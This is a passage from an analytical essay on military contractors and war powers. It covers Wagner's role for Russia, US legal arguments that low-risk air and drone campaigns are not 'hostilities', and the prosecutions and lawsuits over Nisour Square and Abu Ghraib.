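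The coalition in Afghanistan offers a useful comparison because dozens of countries sent troops to the same war but left at different times. The Dutch government fell in February 2010 in a dispute over whether to extend its mission, and its troops left that summer. Canada ended its combat mission in 2011. A researcher could record how many contractors each country used per soldier and test whether those that used more stayed longer, after allowing for casualties, public opinion and dependence on the United States. Dependence would be difficult to measure because small contingents often relied on American bases, and therefore on American contractors who would not appear in their own figures.

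A second comparison would use the limits on personnel. In Colombia, Congress capped both soldiers and contractors, while in Afghanistan the limits applied only to soldiers. Comparing these two missions directly would prove little because they differed in almost every other way. But if Congress extended an existing troop cap to cover contractors of every nationality, researchers could compare that mission before and after the change with similar missions under the old rules. If the lost-check view is right, the mission with the stricter cap should shrink or end sooner, or at least face more votes in Congress. If contractors merely follow troops, the change should affect little besides the cost and difficulty of the work.

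Quantitative research has mostly addressed a different question. In a 2013 article, the political scientists Seden Akcinaroglu and Elizabeth Radziszewski studied African civil wars between 1990 and 2008 in which governments hired private military companies. They found that the deadlier wars ended sooner when more companies were competing for the work. They reasoned that a company with rivals gains more by performing well than by letting the war drag on. This counts against the simple idea that companies always prolong wars for profit. But those governments were fighting rebels at home, often for their own survival, and had good reason to want a quick victory. The lost-check view concerns a distant government that can continue a war without winning it, and the study cannot show how long such a government will stay.

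### Russia's Wagner Group

Elections cannot explain every government's use of contractors. Russia has no free elections in which voters could remove its leaders over a war, but it relied for almost a decade on the Wagner Group, the best-known private military force. Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman who had become rich on state catering contracts, founded Wagner in 2014, and its men fought in eastern Ukraine that year. Private military companies had no legal status in Russia and mercenary work was a crime there, which made it easier for the government to deny any link to Wagner. Prigozhin also denied any connection until September 2022 and sued journalists who reported it.

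Wagner fighters went to Syria in 2015 to support President Bashar al-Assad alongside the Russian air force. In February 2018, several hundred pro-government fighters, many of them Russians, attacked a position near Deir ez-Zor where American special forces were working with local allies. American officers called the Russian military, which said the attackers were not its people. American aircraft and artillery then destroyed the force. Estimates of the dead ranged from a few dozen to about 300, but Moscow at first acknowledged the deaths of only five Russian citizens. Moscow's denial that the fighters were its own probably helped both governments avoid a crisis, because neither had to treat the battle as a clash between the Russian and American armies.

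The private company Wagner let Russia send fighters to the Central African Republic, Libya and Mali at little cost and disclaim what they did. In several places, it also earned money from gold, diamonds or payments by the host government. Unsuccessful ventures were easy to abandon. When Wagner left northern Mozambique within months of arriving in 2019, after Islamist insurgents killed some of its men, the Russian state lost little prestige. Wagner also helped conceal deaths, but the Kremlin could already hide those of its own soldiers, because President Vladimir Putin had made military deaths in peacetime special operations a state secret in 2015.

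In Ukraine, Wagner was mainly useful as a source of men whom most Russians would not miss. From the summer of 2022, Prigozhin toured prisons and promised pardons to convicts who survived six months at the front. When Putin ordered the call-up of 300,000 reservists that September, hundreds of thousands of Russians left the country, but recruiting prisoners caused no such flight. Wagner sent the convicts in waves against the city of Bakhmut, which it captured in May 2023. Prigozhin put his losses there at about 20,000 dead. The BBC's Russian service and the news site Mediazona later obtained records of payments to families that showed almost the same total, including more than 17,000 convicts.

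This is substitution in the sense that Schooner and Swan use, on a scale that no American contractor approached. It also suggests that an authoritarian government can fear the reaction to its own soldiers' deaths, even if the danger is unrest or people fleeing the country rather than electoral defeat. But the secrecy broke down. By 2023, Prigozhin, whom the government had hired partly to keep the war quiet, had become one of its loudest critics, posting videos of his dead fighters and blaming Defense Minister Sergei Shoigu for withholding ammunition.

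In June 2023, the Defense Ministry ordered all volunteer units to sign contracts with it by July 1, which would have ended Prigozhin's independence. He refused. On the night of June 23, he accused the army of attacking his camps and sent his men across the border into Russia. By morning, they held the military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don that was directing much of the war, and a column was driving toward Moscow. Wagner shot down several aircraft and killed some of their crew. The column stopped about 200 kilometers from the capital after President Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus negotiated a deal. Three days later, Putin ended what was left of the official deniability by saying that the state had fully funded Wagner and had paid it about 86 billion rubles, roughly $1 billion, in the year to May 2023. Prigozhin died in a plane crash on August 23.

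Russia's interventions continued without him. In Ukraine, the Defense Ministry had already begun recruiting convicts itself, and it attracted other volunteers with large signing bonuses, so it could keep fighting without another unpopular call-up. In Africa, the ministry created Africa Corps, a force under its own command, which arrived in Burkina Faso and Niger in 2024. Wagner announced in June 2025 that it was leaving Mali, where rebels had killed dozens of its fighters the previous summer, and Africa Corps took its place. Wagner stayed longer in the Central African Republic, while Moscow pressed the government to accept Africa Corps instead.

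Russia's shift from Wagner to Defense Ministry forces allows a rough before-and-after comparison. Russia gave up most of the deniability Wagner had provided but stayed in the countries where the company had been fighting. At the start of 2026, the Russians fighting in Mali served under the Defense Ministry, and many of them had fought for Wagner.

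## How American law treats force that puts few soldiers at risk

Russia's parliament had no real say over where Wagner or Africa Corps fought. The US Constitution gives Congress much more say, since only Congress can declare war, raise an army or pay for either. But the president commands the forces, and presidents have sent troops abroad many times without a vote in Congress. Some of their lawyers have defended this partly by arguing that few Americans would be in danger.

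Dickinson argues in *Drones, Automated Weapons, and Private Military Contractors* that drones and contractors made that defense possible. If she is right, the lost-check view applies to law as well as to public opinion, because a government that replaces its soldiers with them may also avoid its duty to ask Congress.

### What the War Powers Resolution requires

Congress passed the War Powers Resolution in 1973, over President Richard Nixon's veto, to prevent another Vietnam. The president must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending armed forces into "hostilities" or into a situation where hostilities are clearly imminent. He must then end the operation within sixty days unless Congress approves it, though he can take up to thirty more to withdraw troops safely. Scott R. Anderson (2026) explains in *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days* that the sixty days run from the report,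 so the deadline can fall 62 days after the first shot. Under section 8(a), funding an operation does not count as approving it.

The law does not define "hostilities." According to Just Security, a House committee explained in 1973 that it preferred the word to "armed conflict" because it was somewhat broader and covered confrontations in which nobody had yet fired. The executive branch reads it more narrowly. In *Libya and War Powers*, his testimony to the Senate as the State Department's legal adviser, Koh (2011) cites a 1975 letter in which government lawyers took the word to mean American units "actively engaged in exchanges of fire" with enemy forces. An exchange requires both sides to shoot, so even before armed drones, this definition did not easily cover bombing an enemy who could not shoot back.

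The Constitution raises the separate question of whether an operation amounts to a "war" that needs Congress's approval before it starts. A short operation could meet the sixty-day limit and still be unconstitutional.

### Kosovo in 1999

Dickinson's first case is the air campaign that President Bill Clinton began against Yugoslavia on March 24, 1999, without explicit approval from Congress. Americans still remembered the soldiers who had died in Mogadishu, Somalia, in 1993, and Clinton wanted to stop the ethnic cleansing in Kosovo without losing more soldiers. During the 78 days of bombing, American aircraft flew 23,208 of the 37,000 sorties, and no American died in combat. About 500 Yugoslav civilians were killed. Drones scouted targets but did not yet carry weapons. The United States had about 1.5 contractors for every soldier in the Balkans.

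Congress could not agree on a position. A House measure to authorize the air strikes failed on a 213–213 tie. The House also voted 427–2 against declaring war, rejected a withdrawal, and voted 249–180 to block money for ground troops. Congress then provided $12.9 billion for the campaign.

The bombing ran more than two weeks past the sixty-day limit. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, argued that, despite section 8(a), Congress had approved the campaign by funding it. Dickinson acknowledges that the office did not explain why the president had the constitutional power to act in the first place. Low risk to Americans was therefore a reason for Clinton's strategy but not the government's main legal argument in 1999. It became one when later lawyers cited Kosovo as a precedent.

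### Libya in 2011

In March 2011, Muammar Qadhafi's forces were about to retake the rebel city of Benghazi, and the United Nations Security Council authorized force to protect civilians. President Barack Obama ordered air strikes on March 19 without a vote in Congress. The Justice Department's *Authority to Use Military Force in Libya* (2011), a memorandum dated April 1, records the advice its lawyers gave the attorney general before the strikes began.

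Under the lawyers' two-part test, the operation had to serve an important national interest, and its "anticipated nature, scope, and duration" had to fall short of war. They wrote that generally only "prolonged and substantial military engagements" would count as war, and that these typically involved "exposure of U.S. military personnel to significant risk over a substantial period." Obama had ruled out ground troops, and the lawyers expected few American casualties. Air strikes also "avoided the difficulties of withdrawal and risks of escalation" that come with a ground force. Once troops are on the ground and under attack, Congress may have little choice about whether to fight.

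The test depends on what the president expects, as Lawfare's *Is the Obama Administration's Original Legal Rationale for the Libya Intervention* points out. An operation that seems small and safe in advance can pass, even if it later grows.

The sixty days ran out on May 20, but American drones continued to attack. They made 145 strikes over about seven months, almost half of the American total, while crewed American aircraft mostly supported the allies. Some administration lawyers argued, over the objections of the Office of Legal Counsel, that these operations were not "hostilities" at all. Koh gave the Senate four reasons:

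- The mission was limited, because American forces were supporting a NATO operation to protect civilians.
- The exposure of American forces was limited, with no casualties and no active exchanges of fire.
- The risk of escalation was limited, since there were no American ground troops.
- The military means were limited, because American violence was modest in "frequency, intensity, and severity."

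Koh said the answer might have been different if any one of these had been missing. He also said the Congress of 1973 was mainly worried about the safety of American forces, but denied that his theory was indifferent to foreign deaths.

Dickinson summarizes the argument as claiming that fighting that did not risk American casualties did not count as warfare. This describes Koh's second reason well but leaves out his fourth, which concerns the harm American forces do to others.

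The House again neither approved the campaign nor stopped it. On June 3, it rejected a withdrawal by 148–265 and voted 268–145 to criticize Obama for failing to give Congress a "compelling rationale." Three weeks later, it refused to authorize the campaign, by 123–295, and also rejected a measure to limit its funding.

### The campaign against ISIS

Dickinson's third case is the air war against the Islamic State, or ISIS, in Iraq and Syria from August 2014. American and allied forces carried out more than 3,700 strikes in ten months. Obama ruled out lasting ground combat. In mid-2015 the Pentagon had 41,900 contractors in Central Command's area. Contractors maintained drones, loaded bombs onto them and analyzed their video.

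The campaign against ISIS gives Dickinson's argument the least support. The administration relied mainly on laws from 2001 and 2002 that had authorized force against al-Qaeda and in Iraq, although ISIS and al-Qaeda were fighting each other in Syria. Because it relied on those laws, it did not need to argue that the campaign was too safe to require approval. By Dickinson's own figures, drones made only about 15 percent of the strikes, compared with almost half in Libya, though she says they mattered even more in this campaign. Her main claim is that government lawyers could now argue that a similar future campaign needs no approval because few troops are at risk.

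### Drug boats in 2025

In September 2025, the US military began destroying boats in the Caribbean that the administration said were carrying drugs. The notice to Congress started the War Powers Resolution's sixty-day limit, which expired on November 3. T. Elliot Gaiser, the head of the Office of Legal Counsel, told lawmakers that the administration did not need an extension because the law did not apply, KVIA reported.

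The Washington Examiner's *Trump administration argues Caribbean strikes do not meet requirements to be regulated* quotes a senior official as saying that the War Powers Resolution, even on its broadest reading, covered "placing U.S. servicemembers in harm's way." The official argued that the operations did "not rise to the level of 'hostilities'" because drones launched from distant ships were making most of the strikes and the boats' crews could not hit back.

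The official's argument goes much further than Koh's. Koh could also point to a Security Council resolution, a NATO command and a promise to keep the violence modest, while the official relies almost entirely on the safety of Americans. Experts told the Daily Herald that the same reasoning would cover any president's use of drones or other weapons fired from beyond the enemy's reach. The Quaker lobbying group FCNL (2026) argues that the framers left presidents a limited power to defend the country, with no exemption for lethal operations that are unlikely to hurt American troops.

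Democrats and at least one Republican complained that the administration had shared too little of its legal reasoning. In October the Senate voted 48–51 against a resolution to stop the boat strikes, and in November it voted 49–51 against one to bar an attack on Venezuela. In January 2026, American troops entered Caracas and seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Office of Legal Counsel judged that operation by the same two-part test it had used for Libya, according to a Brookings account of a discussion among legal experts. Low risk to soldiers evidently helps a president's lawyers justify the use of force, but they can do so without it.

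### The Iran war in 2026

Trump bombed three Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the Senate then voted 53–47 against requiring its approval for further attacks (Ruhl 2026, *Reasserting Congressional War Powers*). The war that began on February 28, 2026, was much larger. Anderson (2026) wrote in *The Law of Going to War with Iran, Redux* that it pushed even the executive branch's broad view of presidential power to its limits.

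The sixty days ended on May 1. In a letter to Congress that day, Trump accepted that hostilities had begun in February but said they had "terminated," because American and Iranian forces had not exchanged fire since a ceasefire on April 7. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told senators that a ceasefire could "pause or stop" the clock, according to Axios' *Trump declares hostilities with Iran "terminated"* (2026). Democrats replied that the American blockade of Iranian ports was a form of hostilities.

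Anderson largely agrees with the Democrats. The law also covers situations where hostilities are imminent. On April 19, American forces disabled an Iranian ship's engine with gunfire. On May 4, the navy began escorting merchant ships through the Strait of Hormuz, and Iranian forces attacked the navy more than ten times in two days. Anderson notes that the administration could have reused the argument from Libya, that its bombing put American forces at too little risk to count as hostilities, but that the scale of the war made this hard to defend. Instead, the administration treated the fighting as a series of separate episodes. Other presidents had done the same with smaller strikes, a practice the lawyer Brian Finucane calls "salami slicing."

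When the ceasefire collapsed in July, Trump formally told Congress that military action had restarted, which began a new sixty-day period (CBS News, *Military action against Iran formally restarted last week, Trump told lawmakers*, 2026). Senators from both parties asked whether the administration was evading the law (IANS, *Trump’s Iran war authority faces scrutiny*, 2026). The war continued after the new period ended in September.

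Congress voted on the war repeatedly, and the table shows some of the closest results. The April votes are from Anderson, and the others are from ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026), the Associated Press' *House again OKs resolution seeking to halt military action in Iran* (2026) and CBS News' *Iran war powers measure falls short in Senate, despite new GOP support* (2026).

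| Date (2026) | Chamber | Vote to end or limit the war | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 16 | House | 213–214 | Failed |
| April 30 | Senate | 47–50 | Failed |
| June 23 | Senate | 50–48 | Passed, after the House |
| July 23 | House | narrow majority | Passed |
| July 23 | Senate | — | Failed |
| September 24 | Senate | 49–50 | Failed |

*US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war* (Zengerle, 2026) reports that in June both chambers of Congress directed a president to withdraw forces from hostilities for the first time since the War Powers Resolution took effect. The White House said the measure had "no significance." It was a concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president for his signature, and the Supreme Court's 1983 decision in INS v. Chadha cast serious doubt on whether Congress can bind him that way. Congress could pass a joint resolution instead, but the president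 can veto it, and overriding him takes two-thirds of each chamber.

Republicans lost both chambers of Congress in November, and Trump conceded that unhappiness about the war had contributed. But Anderson (2026), in *Congress’s Options for Ending the Iran War*, expects the new Democratic majorities to lack the votes to overcome a filibuster or a veto. They will have to attach limits to bills that Trump needs. His request for an additional $67 billion for the war is one opportunity. Zengerle (2026), in *Can a new US Congress mean an end to the Iran war?*, describes the request and the Democrats' proposals to cut off the money.

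### How much contractors contributed

Neither the Libya memorandum nor Koh's testimony mentions contractors. The memorandum does not discuss drones either, and the United States did not announce that it was sending armed Predators to Libya until later in April. Its constitutional argument rested on air strikes without ground troops, and its main precedents were the bombing campaigns in Bosnia and Kosovo, where the attacking aircraft had crews. Drones mattered more to Koh's argument because they let American strikes continue after crewed aircraft had mostly moved into support roles.

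Dickinson writes that the casualty count in Kosovo was so low largely because official figures leave out drones and contractors. But she identifies no contractor who died in that air campaign, and most contractors arrived after the bombing. A simpler explanation for the absence of combat deaths is that pilots flew high above a weaker enemy. The two contractors she names who died in Libya worked for the CIA and were killed in September 2012, almost a year after the air campaign there ended.

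Contractors also help keep drones flying, as Dickinson's figure of up to 350 people for a single patrol suggests. But most of those people work far from the enemy. If airmen had done the contractors' jobs, the military would have needed more people in uniform, but few more of them would have died.

Contractors made a larger difference on the ground, where they kept the peacekeeping force in Kosovo to about 7,000 troops. If the Balkan ratio of 1.5 contractors per soldier also held in Kosovo, replacing every contractor with a soldier would have produced a force of about 17,500. A force that size would have been politically awkward, but the Office of Legal Counsel had already approved deployments of about 20,000 troops to Haiti in 1994 and Bosnia in 1995 without a vote in Congress. Contractors therefore helped presidents avoid attention, much as they did under the troop caps in Afghanistan,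 but the lawyers did not need them to justify deploying without a vote.

### Whether presidents would have acted anyway

Earlier presidents avoided the sixty-day limit even when Americans were dying. Koh recalls that the Reagan administration denied that marines in Lebanon were in hostilities after attacks had killed four of them and wounded several dozen. That administration also did not acknowledge hostilities in Grenada, where nearly twenty Americans died. The Clinton administration did not apply the limit in Somalia, where ground combat killed more than two dozen. The Iran war fits this pattern. Only two of the five recent campaigns, Libya and the boat strikes, continued past sixty days on the argument that Americans were safe.

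Executive Functions' *Law is Irrelevant to the U.S. Attack on Iran* goes further and calls the Office of Legal Counsel's opinions on force "famously promiscuously permissive." On this account, law already hardly restrains presidents, so weapons that put fewer soldiers at risk remove little legal restraint.

The same article suggests that restraint comes from Congress and the public, who have occasionally forced presidents to limit a war, as in Vietnam, Lebanon and Somalia, but usually only after a disaster. In all three cases, the disaster included the deaths of American troops. This supports Dickinson's political claim better than her legal one. Clinton chose to fight in Kosovo from the air because he feared another Mogadishu, and he probably would not have sent an army to fight its way in. Air power made the intervention possible, and lawyers then found a legal justification for it.

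The law can still affect politics by setting a deadline. On April 30, Senator Susan Collins, a Republican, voted for the first time to end the Iran war, explaining that fighting past sixty days without approval would be unlawful. Anderson thinks the limit gives members of the president's party a neutral reason to oppose him. If a campaign does not count as hostilities, the limit does not apply, and a senator like Collins loses that reason.

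### A campaign with no soldiers in danger

In the 1999 Kosovo campaign, American crews delivered over 23,000 weapons while Yugoslav forces fired more than 700 missiles at allied aircraft. The campaign plainly involved hostilities. If the United States had instead used autonomous aircraft launched from beyond the enemy's reach, it could have hit the same targets and killed the same 500 or so civilians. But by the reasoning behind the boat strikes, the campaign would not have involved hostilities, because no American would have been in danger.

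The size of the campaign makes no difference. If *r* is the average risk to American personnel from each strike and *n* is the number of strikes, their total exposure is

E = *r* × *n*

When *r* is zero, E is zero whether the United States carries out ten strikes or a hundred thousand, so a test based only on E can never require a vote on a war fought entirely by machines.

Real campaigns would seldom be that safe. Iran struck American bases in the region, and an enemy with long-range missiles could do the same to a country that sent only drones. The exemption would matter most against enemies who cannot strike back, such as the crews of small boats or a militia without missiles. Government lawyers could also avoid the result by following Koh. His fourth reason would probably fail in a campaign on the scale of Kosovo, because he told the Senate that the bombing in Libya was far smaller than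 that.

A serious argument for the risk test is that machines are easier to withdraw than troops, so Congress keeps more freedom to end a war. Congress wrote the War Powers Resolution partly to stop presidents from trapping troops in a war that it could not then end. But since Chadha, Congress has needed either a veto-proof majority or a bill that the president badly wants to force a withdrawal, so the ease of withdrawing machines mostly helps the president.

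Autonomous weapons would also weaken the courts as a check on war. Courts have generally avoided disputes over war powers, and they usually hold that members of Congress cannot sue. Anderson thinks service members have the clearest right to sue, because the war endangers them personally. A war that endangered no service members would leave no plaintiffs with that claim. In 2016, a judge dismissed a soldier's case partly because he had not based it on the danger of injury or death.

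Congress's strongest check on a war is its control of funding, which matters less when the war is cheap. Anderson expects Congress to push back hardest when a war lasts long enough to require extra funds. The Pentagon wants its planned Autonomous Warfare Command to win wars with inexpensive drones. A president who could fight a campaign from existing stocks would have no reason to send Congress a request like the one for $67 billion, and lawmakers would lose a chance to set conditions.

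### Measuring the destruction

One alternative is to ask how much harm American forces do to others. Some of the wording for this already exists in the 1994 opinion on Haiti, where the Office of Legal Counsel considered whether American forces would "suffer or inflict substantial casualties." Justice Department lawyers quoted that phrase in their Libya memorandum, but their general test gave more prominence to the danger to Americans. If they treated either kind of casualty as enough, a large autonomous campaign could be a war even if every American stayed at home. Koh's fourth factor could bring such a campaign under the statute if severe violence counted as hostilities whatever the risk to Americans.

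A broader proposal would cover force of any scale. In 2021, Senators Chris Murphy, Mike Lee and Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that defined hostilities as any use of lethal force by or against American forces, including remote or intermittent force. It did not pass. Its definition would have covered the boat strikes, which a test based on heavy destruction might miss because each strike was small. Presidents would object that a single drone strike should not start a legal clock. The burden would be modest if Congress adopted only the definition, because the statute would still not require a vote on operations that ended within sixty days. The bill as written would be more burdensome because it also cut the sixty days to twenty.

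The War Powers Resolution and the Constitution may therefore need different thresholds. A low threshold suits the Resolution, which already allows short operations. The Constitution requires Congress to approve a war before it begins, so its threshold has to be higher, and the expected scale of destruction is a sensible measure to use.

Measuring that scale would be difficult. Estimates of foreign deaths are uncertain, and the government would be estimating deaths from its own attack. The number of weapons fired is easier to check, because the Pentagon has to replace them, but one small drone that picks out a person can kill as surely as a large bomb. A fixed number would also tempt presidents to stop just below it. Any total would have to carry over from one round of fighting to the next, or a president could reset it after a ceasefire, as Trump restarted the sixty-day clock.

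## Who answered for contractors' abuses

A soldier suspected of murdering a bystander or torturing a prisoner can face a court-martial. When the suspect was a contractor in Iraq or Afghanistan, prosecutors and victims first had to find a court that could hear the case. Even when they found one, they usually faced another obstacle.

### Which court could try a contractor

For years, Iraq could not prosecute most foreign contractors for crimes they committed in Iraq. The Coalition Provisional Authority (2004), the American-led administration of occupied Iraq, revised a decree called Order 17 in June 2004, the day before it handed power to an Iraqi government. The revised order protected foreign contractors from arrest, detention and trial by Iraqi authorities for acts they performed under the terms of their contracts.

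On paper, this immunity covered only acts done under the contract, which would not include shooting bystanders. But the order allowed the country that had sent a contractor to certify that he had kept to his contract, and Iraqi courts had to accept the certificate as conclusive. That country could also waive the immunity in writing. Washington therefore decided whether an Iraqi judge could try a guard who worked for the State Department. Iraqis who worked for the same companies had no immunity.

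Order 17 left other countries free to hold trials at home, but American law had a gap. The military used to court-martial civilians who accompanied it abroad. In 1957 and 1960, the Supreme Court ruled this unconstitutional because courts-martial denied civilians some rights they would have had in an ordinary court. Most federal criminal law does not apply overseas, so many crimes by these civilians then went unpunished unless the host country prosecuted them.

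In 2000, Congress passed the Military Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Act (MEJA), which allowed civilian federal courts to try people who committed serious crimes abroad while working for the Pentagon or its contractors. The D.C. Circuit describes the law in *United States v. Slatten* (2017), an appeals court decision on the Nisour Square shootings.

The Abu Ghraib scandal showed that the law was too narrow, because some of the contractors at the prison worked for the Interior Department. In 2004, Congress extended it to contractors for any federal agency, but only to the extent that their jobs supported the Pentagon's mission overseas. Senator Charles Schumer said the change closed a loophole that had let contractors escape punishment for their crimes.

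The amendment could not apply to earlier crimes. Military courts convicted 11 soldiers over the abuse at Abu Ghraib, but prosecutors never charged a contractor. The gap in MEJA does not fully explain this, because prosecutors could have tried using other laws. Gambone and McGarry list some that were already in force, including statutes against torture and war crimes. In 2006, a federal jury convicted a CIA contractor, David Passaro, of assaulting an Afghan detainee who later died.

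Senator Graham's 2006 amendment created another way to prosecute contractors by putting them under military law in operations such as Iraq. This revived courts-martial of civilians, which the Supreme Court had rejected, so an American defendant would have a serious constitutional argument against being tried this way. The military first used the amendment in 2008 against Alaa Mohammad Ali, an Iraqi-Canadian interpreter accused of stabbing another contractor. He pleaded guilty to lesser charges and received a five-month sentence. The highest military appeals court upheld his conviction in 2012, partly because he was not American. The ruling left open whether the military could court-martial an American contractor.

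The 2008 agreement that ended contractors' immunity in Iraq had a clearer effect. In August 2009, Danny Fitzsimons, a British guard, shot dead two Western colleagues in Baghdad. An Iraqi court convicted him of murder about 18 months later and sentenced him to 20 years in prison. The crime was simple, and the evidence was in the same city as the court. The Nisour Square shootings happened while the immunity was still in force, and the United States would not let Iraqi courts try the guards.

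### The shootings at Nisour Square

On September 16, 2007, a car bomb exploded in Baghdad near an American diplomat Blackwater was protecting. A support team called Raven 23 drove out in four armored vehicles. According to the D.C. Circuit, its shift leader ignored an order to meet the main team at a checkpoint and took the convoy to Nisour Square, a traffic circle he wanted to block. Iraqi police helped the guards stop traffic.

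Two or three minutes later, a shot hit the driver of a white Kia sedan in the forehead. A Blackwater analyst had warned days earlier that bombers might use this type of car. Two Iraqi police officers went to help the driver, and one waved at the convoy to stop shooting. When the car rolled forward, the guards fired on it heavily, launched grenades that set it on fire, and killed the passenger.

The guards then shot people south of the square who were running away or looking for cover. One guard radioed that the convoy was under fire, but others could not find an attacker. A team member saw a colleague shoot an Iraqi whose hands were up. Guards kept shooting as the convoy drove out of the square. In all, they killed or wounded at least 31 civilians. Iraqi authorities counted 17 dead and the FBI counted 14, according to the Tamil Guardian's *UN criticises Trump after pardon of Blackwater contractors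 responsible for Iraqi massacre*. American prosecutors used the FBI's figure.

### Thirteen years of prosecution

The prosecution almost failed because of the government's own inquiry. Immediately after the shootings, the State Department required the guards to explain what had happened. The Constitution bars prosecutors from using compelled statements, or evidence derived from them, against the people who made the statements. Some grand jury witnesses had relied on the guards' accounts, so in 2009 a judge dismissed the charges against all the defendants.

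In 2011, the appeals court agreed that prosecutors could not use the statements but told the judge to examine separately how far the statements had tainted the case. The Justice Department assigned new prosecutors, who started again with a new grand jury. The episode shows a weakness in Dickinson's proposal for administrative accountability. An agency that quickly questions its staff learns what went wrong, but the questioning can make a criminal trial much harder.

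By the time of the new indictments, the legal deadline for charging Nicholas Slatten with manslaughter had passed, and in 2014 the appeals court ordered the judge to drop the charges against him. Murder has no such deadline, so prosecutors charged him with first-degree murder instead. He argued that they were punishing him for his successful appeal, but the court disagreed.

The guards also argued that MEJA did not cover them because they worked for the State Department. The government answered that the Pentagon's mission in Iraq had grown to include rebuilding the country and that the diplomats were part of that work. Its witnesses added that Army platoons had escorted diplomats until Blackwater took over most of the job, which freed the platoons for other duties. The D.C. Circuit accepted both points. By this reasoning, a contractor who does a soldier's job supports the Pentagon's mission,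 so replacing soldiers helped bring the guards under American law.

Three of the guards called this reading of the law "virtually boundless" in their petition to the Supreme Court, *Slough v. United States* (2018). The justices did not take the case. But even under this reading, a guard at an embassy in a country where the Pentagon has no mission could fall outside MEJA, because the broader House bill never became law.

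The trial took place in the summer of 2014, and the jury deliberated for seven weeks. A fifth guard, Jeremy Ridgeway, had pleaded guilty and testified against the others. The table gives the jury's findings and the sentences the judge imposed before and after the appeal. It draws on the appeals ruling and the Justice Department's *Former Blackwater Employee RE-Sentenced for Fatal 2007 Shooting at Nisur Square* (2019) and *Former Blackwater Employee Sentenced to Life Imprisonment for Murder in 2007 Shooting*.

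| Guard | Convictions | 2015 sentence | 2019 sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicholas Slatten | First-degree murder | Life | Life, after retrial |
| Paul Slough | 13 manslaughters, 17 attempts | 30 years and a day | 15 years |
| Evan Liberty | 8 manslaughters, 12 attempts | 30 years and a day | 14 years |
| Dustin Heard | 6 manslaughters, 11 attempts | 30 years and a day | 12 years, 7 months |

The 30-year terms came from a law that sets a long minimum sentence for using certain firearms in a violent crime. In 2017, the appeals court ruled that applying it in this case was cruel and unusual punishment. The court also overturned Slatten's conviction because his jury had not heard statements in which another guard claimed to have fired the first shots. Slatten's next jury could not agree on a verdict. Another jury convicted him in December 2018, according to *Ex-Blackwater contractor sentenced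 to life in Iraq shootings*.

In September 2019, Judge Royce Lamberth told the other three guards that they had been "firing wildly into cars." He said their sentences showed what kind of country the United States was: "We hold our Armed Forces and our contractors accountable for their actions."

On December 22, 2020, just over six years after a jury first convicted them, President Trump pardoned all four men. The White House stressed their military service and said the lead Iraqi investigator might have had ties to insurgents. Trump did not pardon Ridgeway, who had admitted his guilt. Haider Ahmed, whom the guards had shot four times, asked why he had bothered to testify. UN Geneva (2020) quotes the chair of a United Nations working group on mercenaries, who said the pardons violated American obligations under international law to hold war criminals accountable.

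Presidents have pardoned soldiers as well as contractors. In 2019, Trump pardoned Clint Lorance, an Army officer convicted of murdering Afghan villagers, and Mathew Golsteyn, another officer, who was awaiting court-martial for murder. The disputes over compelled statements and jurisdiction more clearly show the difficulty of trying contractors, because they helped delay the first convictions for seven years.

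In July 2015, Law360's *USA v. SLOUGH et al* reported that the court in the criminal case had denied the victims' families restitution. Blackwater had settled several of their lawsuits on confidential terms in January 2010, shortly after a judge dismissed the first indictment. The settlements spared the company a public trial over its part in the killings. The father of a boy who died in the square told The Intercept (2015) that he still woke at night yelling.

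### Abu Ghraib detainees go to civil court

Prosecutors brought no criminal case against the contractors at Abu Ghraib, so former detainees sought damages from the companies. One group sued Titan, which had supplied interpreters, and CACI, which had supplied interrogators. The D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 against the detainees in *Saleh v. Titan Corporation* (2009).

The majority relied on the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the United States for some kinds of harm but not for harm arising from combat in wartime. That exception protects the government and does not mention contractors, but the judges decided that Congress must have wanted to keep ordinary injury law off the battlefield. They concluded that nobody could use that law to sue a company working within a military operation under military command. Judge Merrick Garland dissented, and his reasoning reappeared 17 years later.

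The ruling did not bind courts elsewhere. In 2012, the company that had inherited Titan's liabilities agreed to pay $5.28 million to 71 former detainees, or about $74,000 each. CACI continued to contest the claims against it in court.

In 2008, four Iraqis sued CACI in Virginia. The three who eventually won a verdict were Suhail Al Shimari, a school principal, Asa'ad Al-Zuba'e, a fruit seller, and Salah Al-Ejaili, a journalist. In late 2003, interrogators and soldiers at Abu Ghraib prison had abused detainees with sexual assault, forced nudity, dogs and prolonged stress positions. The plaintiffs began with 20 claims, some under state law and others under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that foreigners used to sue in federal court over violations of international law. By trial, two claims remained, both under the Alien Tort Statute, one for conspiracy to commit torture and the other for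 conspiracy to commit cruel, inhuman and degrading treatment.

According to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Following Radical Supreme Court Ruling, Appeals Court Strikes Down Historic Verdict* (2026), a statement by the plaintiffs' lawyers, the case against CACI survived more than 20 motions to dismiss and was the only lawsuit by post-9/11 torture victims to reach trial. The first jury could not agree on a verdict in April 2024. In November, a second jury ordered CACI to pay each plaintiff $3 million in compensation and $11 million in punitive damages, a total of $42 million.

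On March 12, 2026, the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and neighboring states, upheld the verdict 2–1. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fourth Circuit Affirms $42 Million Jury Verdict in Abu Ghraib Case* (2026) describes how the majority answered CACI's defenses. CACI claimed a share of the government's immunity but had never argued that the government authorized the specific abuse. It also argued that judges should not review military decisions. The majority replied that judges can decide whether such conduct was lawful, even if they may not be able to decide whether it was reasonable.

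CACI also objected that American law does not normally apply to conduct abroad. The majority answered that the United States had controlled Abu Ghraib as fully as it controls its naval base at Guantánamo Bay, and that some of the wrongdoing, such as an attempted cover-up, had happened in the United States. CACI, which supplied the interrogators, tried to make the government that hired it pay the damages, but the government was immune. If the verdict had survived, CACI would have paid without any contribution from the government.

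### How *Cisco* ended the case

Congress had never passed a law saying that a foreign torture victim could sue an American company. The Alien Tort Statute lets federal courts hear certain claims by foreigners but does not itself create a right to sue. The First Congress passed it after incidents in which Americans had mistreated foreign diplomats. Courts hardly used it until 1980, when an appeals court allowed a Paraguayan family to sue a torturer under it.

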